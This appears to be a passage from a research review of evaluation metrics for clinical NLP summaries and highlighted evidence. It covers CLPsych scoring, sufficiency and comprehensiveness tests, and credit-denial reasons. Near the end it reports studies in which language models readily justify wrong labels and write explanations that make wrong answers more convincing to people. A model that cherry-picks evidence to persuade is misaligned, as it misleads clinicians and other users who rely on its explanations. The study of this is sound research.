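The CLPsych 2026 task asked for summaries of the posts around a change in well-being or mood, and its scoring made it harder to win with a vague summary. Besides consistency and contradiction, the organisers measured ROUGE-L recall and BERTScore recall, which both fall when a summary leaves out what the expert wrote. They ranked the teams on each measure and averaged the four ranks. *DreamerNLplus* (Zhyrko, Lal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official results for all 13 teams. Six of them appear here with their ranks in brackets.

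| Team (overall rank) | Consistency | Contradiction | ROUGE-L recall | BERTScore recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meronym Labs (1) | .801 (3) | .659 (3) | .266 (6) | .345 (4) |
| DreamerNLplus (2) | .735 (7) | .767 (7) | .285 (4) | .345 (3) |
| USAI (5, tied) | .681 (10) | .849 (13) | .333 (1) | .365 (1) |
| Aurevia (5, tied) | .866 (1) | .625 (2) | .185 (11) | .226 (11) |
| psytechlab (8) | .857 (2) | .571 (1) | .078 (13) | .147 (13) |
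| ULL (12) | .585 (13) | .846 (11) | .262 (7) | .320 (6) |

The two teams with the highest consistency came 11th and last on both recall measures, while the team that won both recall measures came tenth on consistency and last on contradiction. Across all 13 teams, the rank correlation between consistency and BERTScore recall is −.59, so summaries that contained more of the expert's content also tended to conflict with it more. A summary that makes more specific claims can match more of the reference but also has more chances to be wrong.

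The consistency and contradiction measures ranked the teams almost identically, with a correlation of .96, and the two recall measures correlated at .82. Averaging the four ranks is therefore close to averaging two qualities, conflict and content, each counted twice. Meronym Labs ranked first overall without coming first on any measure. USAI and Aurevia tied for fifth with nearly opposite results across the measures, so a clinician can't tell from the overall rank alone which kind of summary to expect.

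Buyanov and colleagues, the psytechlab team, came closest to a controlled test of vagueness. They ran their short prompt on Llama 3.2 for their official result, and also on Qwen3.5, a much larger and newer model. With Qwen3.5, consistency fell to .768 but ROUGE-L recall rose to .119, so its summaries contained more of the experts' wording. The team took the prompt from the best system for timeline summaries in 2025, when there was no recall measure. That system may also have benefited from producing summaries with little content, although those summaries could have been much fuller than psytechlab's.

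Zhyrko and colleagues took the same tendency further by using a fixed template. A program searches the posts for keywords, determines whether adaptive or maladaptive states dominate, and fills in prepared sentences. Three of these sentences appear in every summary, whatever the posts contain. One includes the claim that "adaptive and maladaptive self-states alternate in dominance and suppression". Apart from the names of the detected features, the template allows only a couple of dozen different summaries.

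Zhyrko and colleagues compared the template with the other teams' best submissions. It had the best contradiction score and the third-best consistency, but the worst overall result because of its low recall. They attribute the first two results to the template's stable, logically coherent output, and recommend templates for high-stakes settings where standardized documents matter more than varied language. Vagueness could explain those results at least as well, because a sentence that is roughly true of anyone whose mood changes will rarely contradict an expert. Such a sentence also gives a clinician no information about the particular person.

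Contradiction scores from different years may not be comparable. Buyanov and colleagues describe the 2026 program as averaging each submitted sentence's contradiction probabilities over all reference sentences, then taking the highest average. For the summary that denies any contact with the family, this gives .33, the same as the 2024 formula. But if two of the three submitted sentences each contradicted one reference sentence, the 2024 score would rise to .64 while the 2026 score would stay at .33. If the program also takes the maximum across sequences of posts, as they describe, a single bad sentence could determine a team's result.

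A second summary task in 2026 asked for a pattern of improvement or deterioration that recurs in several people's timelines. Human assessors rated each proposed pattern for how well the cited posts supported it (fit), how often it recurred, and how specific it was:

overall = 0.5 × fit + 0.5 × harmonic mean of recurrence and specificity

The team CtbuY received perfect marks for the fit and recurrence of its deterioration pattern but zero for specificity. The harmonic mean is zero if either value is zero, so the overall score was only .50, against .79 for the winner. This scoring penalizes vagueness heavily, unlike any of the NLI scores.

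The organisers could also have tested some required content directly. Hwang and colleagues instructed their model to name the type of change in each summary of a sequence and to state whether it was an improvement or a deterioration. A program could mark each of these as correct, wrong or missing. Under the consistency formula, a summary that omits the direction of change scores higher than one that gets it wrong and no lower than one that gets it right.

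### Checking each claim against the posts

Buyanov and colleagues warn that strong automatic scores don't guarantee a clinically faithful summary, because a model may omit important evidence or add plausible statements without support. Comparing the summary with the posts themselves would expose the unsupported statements. A checker first splits the summary into claims that can each be true or false separately, then looks for the passage that best supports each one. For a set K of claims and a set T of passages from the posts, the score could be

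support = (1/|K|) × Σ over k in K of [ max over t in T of E(t, k) ]

This score resembles the 2025 entailment score, but it averages over the claims in the summary, so every unsupported claim lowers it. The premises also come from everything the person wrote, not only the passages the system highlighted. The table shows how it might work for the invented post.

| Claim in the summary | Best supporting passage | Entailment (invented) |
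|---|---|---|
| The writer has slept badly for weeks | First sentence | .95 |
| They believe nobody would notice if they were gone | Second sentence | .95 |
| Their sister's calls help | Third sentence | .95 |
| They mention no plan | None | .05 |
| They live alone | None | .05 |

The average is .59. If each claim had its own sentence and the system had highlighted the three supporting passages, the 2025 score would be .95, with or without the last two claims.

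The two low values have different causes. "They live alone" is made up, but "They mention no plan" is correct, and no passage can entail it because it describes what the post leaves out. For such claims, the checker could test the opposite statement, "The writer mentions a plan", and accept the original claim if no passage supports it. But it would wrongly accept the claim if the writer hinted at a plan in words the model didn't recognize, which is a serious risk because the claim might reassure a clinician.

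Claims that combine several posts are also hard to check. In the second invented post, the writer says that the sister is moving abroad. "The writer may soon lose some of their support" follows from the two posts together but from neither alone. A checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time would therefore reject the most useful sentence in the summary. To avoid this, it would have to find the right combination of passages and use them as a single premise.

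Checking a summary against the posts also requires the NLI model to interpret informal forum writing, including sarcasm. If someone wrote "oh sure, everyone would really miss me", a model that took the words literally would find support for the claim that the writer feels valued. Comparing the summary with an expert's reference summary helps because the expert would normally have recognized the sarcasm. The expert has also already decided which facts matter. When checked only against the posts, a summary could have perfect support even if it contained nothing but true claims about the writer's job.

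Support and completeness therefore need separate scores. BSC's *Metrics Explanation* describes a clinical case summarization task in which a language model assigns one score for faithfulness and another for completeness. Faithfulness means that the summary contains only information from the original case, while completeness measures its coverage of key information such as the diagnosis, treatment and outcome.

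An NLI model could measure completeness by testing how well the summary entails each sentence of the expert's summary. This measure, called coverage here, is the average of the highest entailment probability for each expert sentence. The last table uses the four poor summaries again, with an entailment probability of .95 for a supported claim and .05 for an unsupported one.

| Submitted summary | Consistency | Support from the post | Coverage of the expert's summary |
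|---|---|---|---|
| "The writer describes some personal difficulties." | .98 | .95 | .05 |
| "The writer reports weeks of poor sleep." | .98 | .95 | .35 |
| The expert's three sentences and "The writer lives alone." | .98 | .73 | .95 |
| The summary with "They have no contact with their family." | .877 | .65 | .65 |

Consistency is the same for the first three, but the other two scores show what is wrong with each. Both scores still weight every claim equally, so omitting a suicide plan would lower a summary's score no more than omitting poor sleep.

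## Testing whether the highlighted text drove the decision

The measures described so far compare a system's output with the experts' evidence or with the post, so they can't show whether the classifier relied on the highlighted text. The highlight might be "Nobody would notice if I were gone" when the classifier relied on the word "weeks" elsewhere in the post. To find out, a researcher has to change the post and run the classifier again.

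### Removing and isolating the highlight

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two such tests. Let m(x) be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave to the full post x. Let r be the highlighted text and x∖r the post without it. The label stays the same throughout:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

A good highlight has a low sufficiency score, meaning the highlight alone almost preserves the classifier's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the confidence falls when the highlight is removed. The table shows both tests for the highlight "Nobody would notice if I were gone", using invented confidences.

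| Text the classifier processes | Confidence in "moderate" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The full post | .90 | – |
| The highlight alone | .80 | Sufficiency: .90 − .80 = .10 |
| The post without the highlight | .85 | Comprehensiveness: .90 − .85 = .05 |

The highlighted text alone is nearly enough for the label, but removing it barely lowers the classifier's confidence. This can happen when the evidence is repeated. If the writer had added "I doubt anyone would miss me", either sentence might be enough for "moderate", so someone who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Removing both might lower the confidence to .30, for a comprehensiveness of .60.

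*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a comment from a dataset of Wikipedia editors' comments that contained two personal attacks, only one of which the annotators had marked. The marked attack alone fully preserved the classifier's confidence, but removing it lowered that confidence by only .001.

The same pattern can also arise because the classifier assigns "moderate" to almost any text. To check for this, Carton and colleagues run the classifier on an empty text and calculate how much confidence the full text adds, n = m(x) − m(empty). They then rescale both scores so that higher is better:

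normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / n

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / n

The next table applies this to two classifiers that both produced the confidences above but respond differently to an empty post.

| Confidence on an empty post | n | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .60 | .83 | .08 |
| .78 | .12 | .17 | .42 |

For the first classifier, the highlight accounts for most of the confidence that the post adds, so repeated evidence is a likely explanation for the low comprehensiveness. The second classifier's confidence was already .78 with no text, and the highlight raised it by only .02. Carton and colleagues found the second situation in the Wikipedia data, where harmless comments had few or no highlighted words, yet their raw sufficiency looked excellent because the classifier's default was "no attack".

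Repetition can also occur within a highlight. Carton and colleagues test for it by moving randomly chosen words from the highlight back into the rest of the text. If the highlight is repetitive, the words that remain still support the label, so sufficiency worsens slowly. The rest of the text now supports the label too, so comprehensiveness falls quickly. Human highlights showed this pattern in all three single-text classification tasks. If forum posts are similar, low comprehensiveness will often be a poor reason to reject a highlight.

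Methods that score every word don't determine how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the two measures over highlights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On film reviews, averaged comprehensiveness was .187 for LIME and .058 for a baseline of random word scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses the averaged measures for language models. It cites an earlier comparison with four other measures, in which these two gave better scores to more faithful explanations and took little compute.

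### Labels without a classifier

Neither test applies directly to the 2024 CLPsych task, because experts assigned the risk labels, so there is no m(x). A classifier trained on the experts' labels could be used instead, but the scores would depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Carton and colleagues found that, on five of six datasets, the same human highlights had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa, a neural language model, than with logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was the most accurate overall. The scores could also keep changing during training after accuracy had settled.

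The tests do apply when a program assigns the label. With Feng and colleagues' Cup system, for example, a researcher could delete the evidence phrases and have its ten models vote again on the risk level. If the vote never changed, the phrases might still be good evidence for a clinician, but there would be little reason to present them as the basis of the vote.

When a predictor receives only the selected words, as in Lei and colleagues' design, DeYoung and colleagues skip both tests and report only how well the selected words agree with human marks.

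### Text unlike the training data

The main objection to both tests is that they run the classifier on text unlike its training data. Removing "Nobody would notice if I were gone" from the invented post leaves two normal sentences, but removing "not slept properly for weeks" leaves the fragment "I have". If the classifier was trained only on complete posts, its confidence might drop because evidence is missing or because the text is strange, and the score doesn't show which. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered texts should resemble the training data, because an explanation should mean what its users take it to mean.

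The tests can also be manipulated. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), an added algorithm raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from .05 to .65 without changing the classifier's F1 of 58.2.

Normalising the scores only partly addresses this objection. It corrects for a classifier's default label, but the baseline comes from an empty text, which is a very unusual input.

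Soft masking makes the alteration less abrupt. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced it mainly because deleting whole words treats every highlighted word as equally important. *Noiser* (2025) describes the method as randomly masking parts of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's importance. In the comprehensiveness test, a word with an importance of .9 would lose about 90% of the numbers in its embedding, and a word with .2 would lose about 20%. The classifier still receives unusual input, since no ordinary post contains a partly erased word.

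Soft and ordinary scores can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of a hate speech classifier on English posts. The version with the best ordinary sufficiency (−.033) had the third-worst soft sufficiency (.334), while the version with the worst ordinary sufficiency (.293) had the best soft sufficiency (.092).

A more direct solution is to make masked text familiar to the classifier by training it on both complete and masked texts, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does. The paper tests this by masking every word. The classifier then has no information about the text and should do about as well as always predicting the most common label. Classifiers trained only on complete texts did worse than that, which shows that the masking itself harmed their predictions. Those trained on both reached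 the expected level without losing accuracy on complete texts, but they needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on two tasks.

Masking posts is the strongest of the replies, but it has to be done during the classifier's training. If a hospital already uses a classifier trained without masking, retraining it on masked posts produces a different classifier, and tests on the new one don't show what the old one relied on.

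Carton and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa on the human highlights alone. On four of six datasets, the retrained model classified highlights more accurately than the version trained on full texts. Some of the highlights' apparent insufficiency was therefore due to their unfamiliar format. Retraining helps assess human evidence by testing whether a highlight contains enough information for some classifier to learn from, but it doesn't establish what the original classifier used.

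### Sufficiency and the surrounding text

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested whether a low sufficiency score identifies an informative highlight. They used six datasets with human-marked words, covering arguments, film reviews, hate speech, inference between sentences, types of phrase, and names. On each dataset, they trained four language models with 110 to 160 million parameters, three times each. They then measured how sufficient the human-marked words were for the correct label.

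Next, they checked whether models could learn more from highlights with better (lower) sufficiency scores. In one test, they trained a model to find the marked words. In the other, they trained it to assign the label and penalized attention weights that differed from the human marks. If sufficiency measured how informative a highlight was, both kinds of training should have worked better where the scores were low.

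The results did not support this. Sufficiency was unrelated to how well models found the marked words. For BERT, lower sufficiency scores went with a larger benefit from the attention penalty, but the correlation of −.49 came from only six datasets and was not significant (p = .33). For individual texts, the relationship tended to be reversed. The table shows the accuracy of models trained with the penalty on the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where the highlight alone did worst, minus their accuracy on the 10% with the lowest, in percentage points.

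| Model | Task where the penalty helped most | Task where it helped least |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62 | 15 |
| GPT-Neo | 75 | 38 |
| Pythia | 9 | 4 |
| ModernBERT | 1 | −7 |

Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding text, and rename the metric "contextual impact". This fits the formula, since the full text and the highlight differ only in the surrounding words. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made the model more confident that the review was positive than the whole sentence did, because the other words weakened the praise.

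The large gaps in the table are less persuasive because they partly follow from the arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues calculated sufficiency for the correct label. A score of .60 requires the model's confidence in that label to be at least .60 on the full text, so the model must have classified the text correctly. A score of −.60 requires that confidence to be at most .40, so in a task with two labels the model must have been wrong. Extreme scores would therefore separate correct from incorrect predictions even if the highlights were random. The scores came from different models than the ones trained with the penalty, but both sets of models probably classified many of the same texts correctly.

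The surrounding text matters especially for a middle category such as "moderate". If the classifier processes only "Nobody would notice if I were gone", it might shift towards "high" because the sentence about the sister is missing. Its confidence in "moderate" could fall from .90 to .50, giving a poor sufficiency score of .40. The highlight would still be strong evidence of risk, but it wouldn't show that the risk is no higher than moderate.

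### Using sufficiency to choose clinical highlights

In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a practical use of the score on 128,649 pathology reports from cancer registries in New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah. The task was to identify where in the body a cancer had started, out of 69 possible sites. Specialists had marked 99,125 highlights, which averaged 14 words and covered about 4% of a report.

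The team trained two versions of Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts, on 87,252 reports. They then added highlights as separate short training texts, using either all of them or only those that passed a sufficiency cut-off. The lenient cut-off removed highlights for which the classifier's confidence fell by .80 or more, and the strict one removed those with a fall of about .18 or more. (Metzner and colleagues report sufficiency on a reversed scale, where the cut-offs are .2 and .817.) As a control, they added more full reports. Macro F1 in the table weights rare and common cancer sites equally.

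| Training data | Basic model: accuracy | Basic model: macro F1 | Extended model: accuracy | Extended model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | .885 | .567 | .900 | .597 |
| Plus all 96,679 highlights | .888 | .571 | .904 | .617 |
| Plus 94,176 highlights (lenient cut-off) | .890 | .586 | .904 | .620 |
| Plus 80,950 highlights (strict cut-off) | .888 | .580 | .904 | .610 |
| Plus 96,679 more reports | .903 | .611 | .908 | .625 |

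Compared with using all the highlights, the lenient cut-off raised macro F1 by .015 for the basic model and .003 for the extended one. The strict cut-off raised it by .009 for the basic model but lowered it by .007 for the extended one. Adding full reports worked better than adding any set of highlights.

The results were even less regular when the team added only a few highlights for each of ten common sites. For thyroid cancer, the basic model's F1 was zero without highlights, .226 with 100 unfiltered highlights, and .048 with 100 that had passed the lenient cut-off. With 1,000 highlights, the filtered set did better, at .217 compared with .089 for the unfiltered set. Metzner and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is unreliable for selecting highlights that improve a model.

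One reason may be that the score partly reflects how well the classifier has learned a diagnosis. Sufficiency tended to be better for common cancer sites, which Metzner and colleagues attribute to the classifier's greater confidence rather than to better highlights. The strict cut-off removed 30% of the highlights for pancreatic cancer but only 5% of those for breast cancer, which had far more training reports. The filter may also favour highlights from which the classifier has little left to learn, since a highlight passes most easily when the classifier can already predict the diagnosis from it.

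In the same study, the team also trained the models on reports with the highlights removed. On complete test reports, the basic model's accuracy was .881, compared with .885 after training on complete reports. The extended model's accuracy was .900 in both cases. Other parts of the reports evidently repeat enough information to identify the site, so low comprehensiveness in this data doesn't mean that the specialists marked the wrong passages.

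### Three measures with three different winners

A third measure, infidelity, applies to methods that give every feature an importance score. It tests whether those scores predict how much the classifier's output changes when the input changes:

infidelity = average over changes I of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here s is the classifier's score for the label, φ is the list of importance scores, and φ · I is the drop in s that they predict for the change I. If the change removes a single word, the predicted drop is that word's importance. If "gone" has an importance of .30 but removing it lowers s by only .10, the squared error is .04. Lower infidelity is better. The measure can't assess a highlight that has no importance scores.

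*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Its example has four features, called A to D here, and a classifier whose score is 20 when all four are present.

| Features present | Score |
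|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| All except A | 8 |
| All except B | 17 |
| All except C | 18 |
| All except D | 19 |
| A and B | 1 |
| B and C | 7 |
| C and D | 6 |
| A and D | 5 |

The next table compares three explanations, each highlighting its two most important features. Infidelity is the average squared error when the features are removed one at a time.

| Importance of A, B, C, D | Highlight | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
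|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The first has an infidelity of zero because its numbers match the drops from removing each feature separately. But A contributes little without C and D, so A and B alone produce a score of only 1. Removing C and D also leaves only A and B, so the third explanation has the highest comprehensiveness. If the effects of the features simply added up, the first explanation would be best on all three measures.

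Other measures conflict too. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanations that score best on another faithfulness measure may score worst on sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts reflect different meanings of a highlight rather than errors in measuring one fixed property. A highlight can mean that the classifier's decision depended on these words or that these words were enough for it, and either can be true without the other. Evaluators therefore have to decide what users should be able to conclude from a highlight before they choose a measure. A clinician who suspects that a sentence is sarcastic needs to know whether the label would change without it, which comprehensiveness measures. A clinician who wants to read only the highlights needs them to be sufficient.

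### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply this argument to a case where the law requires accurate reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, usually require a US lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their position or correct errors in their records.

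The federal consumer finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that the duty also covers decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the legal requirement remains in force. A 2026 rule changed other parts of Regulation B but kept the notice requirement.

The law doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one based on Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It divides the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

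The choice of reference affects which reasons an applicant receives. In their illustration, the researchers use a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each variable. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the applicant fell short. One of the regulation's examples similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

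Joint effects are harder to divide among factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole joint effect of 4. If the lender had a wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

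With the same numbers, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict. All the factors together add 9.5 to the log-odds, and the table shows both scores for three possible notices.

| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit use and missed payments | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 7 |
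| Credit history and credit use | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 4 |

The Shapley notice scores best on sufficiency, but the second notice would help the applicant more, because correcting its two factors reduces the log-odds by 7 instead of 5.5. This is a reason to prefer comprehensiveness when the purpose is to help people correct their records.

Correcting factors one at a time can also mislead. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test assigns no credit to either factor. The same happens with two sentences that express the same belief. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement for the Shapley ranking, but ask its users to justify using shares of a joint effect to decide which reasons an applicant sees.

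### Faithful highlights and human highlights

The passages that affect a classifier most are often not the ones that people mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared word scores from attention and from LIME on seven datasets. LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven, but attention agreed better with human annotators on five. On film reviews, attention scored .417 for agreement and .129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored .280 and .187. The comparison probably favours LIME somewhat, because LIME and comprehensiveness both test words by removing text.

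The hate speech study by Muscato and colleagues shows a similar conflict on English posts. The version with the highest comprehensiveness (.479) had an IoU F1 of only .141 for overlap with human highlights, while the version with the best overlap (.557) had a comprehensiveness of .380. On Portuguese comments, however, one version was best on both, with an overlap of .716 and a comprehensiveness of .454, so the two measures do not always conflict.

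A change in the prompt can also move them in opposite directions. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked two language models to classify texts in several languages, quote the evidence and explain the decision. The quotes were always in the language of the text, but the explanation was either in that language or in English. The team measured comprehensiveness by how often masking the quoted words changed the label, which required the model's labels but not its confidence.

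On a sentence inference task, asking Qwen2.5 to explain Bengali texts in English raised the quotes' agreement with human marks from .375 to .507. For Hindi texts, the same change lowered comprehensiveness from .719 to .461. Accuracy never changed by more than .01. But for Chinese texts, agreement with the human marks also fell, and on hate speech, English explanations tended to worsen both measures. Banerjee and colleagues recommend checking explanations in the language of the text and treating English ones as summaries, not as a record of the decision.

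Low comprehensiveness for an expert's highlight can also point to a fault in the classifier. Suppose removing "Nobody would notice if I were gone" lowers the confidence in "moderate" by .01, while removing "weeks" lowers it by .50. The first drop could be small because other parts of the text give the same evidence, but that wouldn't explain why the classifier relies so heavily on "weeks".

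## Judging whether the evidence supports the label

A highlight can match what experts marked and drive the classifier's decision without giving any reason to choose this label over the next one. In the invented post, "Nobody would notice if I were gone" is the obvious passage to quote whether the label is "low", "moderate" or "high".

To support "moderate", evidence must be more typical of moderate-risk posts than of posts at the levels above and below. A likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of moderate-risk posts that contain such a passage by the share at the level being compared. A ratio above 1 favours "moderate" over that level. The shares in the table are invented.

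| Passage | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate against low | Moderate against high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief that nobody would notice | 20% | 50% | 55% | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| Support from a relative | 30% | 20% | 8% | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Both, if independent | – | – | – | 1.67 | 2.27 |

The belief is a good reason to reject "low" but is almost no help in judging "high", and the reverse is true of the sister's calls. Only the two together favour "moderate" over both "low" and "high". If the experts had marked only the belief, a system that highlighted just that sentence could still get full marks from any score that compares highlights with expert spans.

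### Evidence for a label the system already knows

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) argues that a rationale should depend on both the text and the predicted label. One way to do this is to predict the label first and then search for evidence supporting it. In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (2020), this order outperformed the baselines with as few as a hundred annotated examples. The same method can produce evidence for every possible label, which is useful when a text shows signs of several categories.

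A system that receives a label can fail by ignoring it. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) describes a model that gave the same explanation for "neutral" and "contradiction", although it described a contradiction. An extra training objective made the explanations follow the label. The paper counts this as an improvement even when the label is wrong, because the explanation then shows why the system made its prediction. A clinician checking whether the label is right has the opposite worry, that the system will find evidence for any label it receives.

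Uluslu and colleagues give some reason for that worry. They conclude that the supplied level is crucial in guiding the explanation, because their model missed cues at low and moderate levels. But they give no counts and didn't rerun the same posts with a higher level, so the cues in those posts may have been harder to find.

A summary can also agree with the label without containing any evidence. As a baseline, *REV* (2022) uses "vacuous" rationales that only combine the text and the label into a sentence. An equivalent here would be "This post shows a moderate risk of suicide", which gives the clinician no information beyond the label.

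### Swapping the label

A label-swap test would separate the effect of the label from that of the post. The tester asks for evidence for a wrong label and checks whether it looks as convincing as the evidence for the right one. A compliant system might return these highlights for the invented post:

| Level in the prompt | Highlights |
|---|---|
| Low | "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps" |
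| Moderate | "Nobody would notice if I were gone" and "My sister calls every Sunday and that helps" |
| High | "not slept properly for weeks" and "Nobody would notice if I were gone" |

Every highlight is an exact quotation, and a clinician who saw only one row would have little reason to doubt its label.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for suicide risk labels. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) ran the nearest equivalent in *EVADE*, using 500 pairs of sentences that could be labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They asked four language models to explain every label for every pair, and allowed them to decline if a label could not reasonably be justified. The models hardly ever declined. Three explained all three labels every time, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 per pair. Four human experts had together justified an average of only 1.76 labels per pair, but this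 comparison exaggerates the difference because the experts explained only labels they had chosen themselves.

Zuo and colleagues then had each model rate how well its own explanations justified their labels, from 0 to 1. Llama 70B's average rating was .85 when it rated explanations one at a time, and .65 when the prompt also contained its explanations for the other labels. Ratings fell for all four models. If clinicians react similarly, evidence for "moderate" will seem stronger on its own than beside evidence for "high".

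Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested how such explanations affect people. They chose the second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions and told language models to convince the audience that these answers were correct. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation, using scores of 1, 3 or 5. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. The starting ratings should have been similar, because the wrong answers were the same in all three cases. Instead, differences between groups of raters were evidently larger than the gains with Claude's and GPT-3.5's explanations.

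These models are long out of date, and a prompt that asks for evidence is milder than one that asks for persuasion. The choice of wrong answers is more relevant to risk labels. Ajwani and colleagues found it almost impossible to argue that an entailment was a contradiction, so for sentence pairs they only had the models argue for "neutral". "High" is similarly close to "moderate", so a system could easily argue for "high" by selecting what to quote. An automatic check of the commonsense explanations found selective evidence in 67 to 79 out of 100, depending on the model.

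Quotations may still be safer than free-form arguments. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some participants received explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it affected the system's verdict. They did not rely on wrong advice more than participants who received no explanation. According to the thesis, quoted evidence may help people notice inconsistencies, but cherry-picked quotations could be highly persuasive. The participants were crowd workers, so clinicians may react differently.

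A swap test for risk labels could have four steps:

1. Choose users on whose level several experts agreed, so that the wrong levels really are wrong.
2. Run the system once for each level, changing only the level in the prompt, and allow it to answer that there is no evidence.
3. Add a control text that sounds like an explanation but contains nothing specific to the post. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses such a control to test whether the mere presence of an explanation changes a judge's decision.
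4. Ask clinicians who don't know the expert label to rate each set of evidence, first alone and then beside the others.

The key result is the rating for the correct level minus the highest rating for a wrong one. If evidence for "moderate" scored 4.2 out of 5 and evidence for "high" scored 4.1, the system's evidence would hardly help readers check the label, despite its high ratings. The same test would work on human annotators, since the students who marked the 2024 reference evidence also knew each user's level.

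The organisers could run a cheaper version of this test without clinicians by giving a system the wrong risk level and scoring its highlights against the existing reference evidence. If recall hardly changed, then recall would not be measuring support for a particular level. The weighted-phrase method of Sandu and colleagues already provides some evidence of this, since it ranked third on recall without using the expert's level.

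The 2024 recall formula also doesn't penalize a system for quoting confounding passages, which tend to accompany wrong labels. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had language models assign labels and quote their evidence. When the models chose the wrong label, they had more often quoted confounding passages than missed the key ones, which fits what Patil found about explanations of wrong answers. Such passages could warn a clinician that a label is doubtful.

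### Results by risk level

Chim and colleagues averaged the scores of all submissions from 2024. The precision of the highlights and the consistency of the summaries were both lower at lower risk levels, while recall was similar at every level.

For low-risk users, systems seem to have found the passages that experts marked but added worrying sentences that the experts had left out. The subtler signs of lower risk don't seem to fully explain the lower precision, because they should also have made systems miss more of the experts' highlights, which would have reduced recall. The formula for precision could also contribute, because if experts marked fewer passages for low-risk users, each prediction had fewer chances of a good match. These averages are also uncertain because there were few low-risk users.

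The absence of risk is hard to highlight because there is often no text to copy. A system can quote a protective factor, such as the sister's calls, or an explicit denial, such as "I would never do anything", but it can't show by quotation that the invented post never mentions a plan.

How much it means when a post doesn't mention a plan depends on how often people with a plan would mention it. Suppose 40% of them would do so in a post like this one. The probability of no mention would then be .60 among people with a plan and 1 among people without one, a ratio of only 1.67 in favour of "no plan". Uluslu and colleagues cite research in which most patients who died by suicide had not told their healthcare providers about suicidal thoughts. People may be franker in forum posts than in appointments, but a system should still report "no plan mentioned" as missing information rather than as reassurance.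 A checklist that marks each risk factor as present, denied or not mentioned could do this better than highlights.

### Legal experts judge the evidence

The most direct way to find out whether evidence supports a label is to ask experts. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) did this in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* for a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The classifier had an F1 of .77. They highlighted its evidence with MaRC, the mask-optimisation method of Brinner and Zarrieß, and with ISR, which tries several word-scoring methods on each text and keeps the highlights that change the prediction most when masked.

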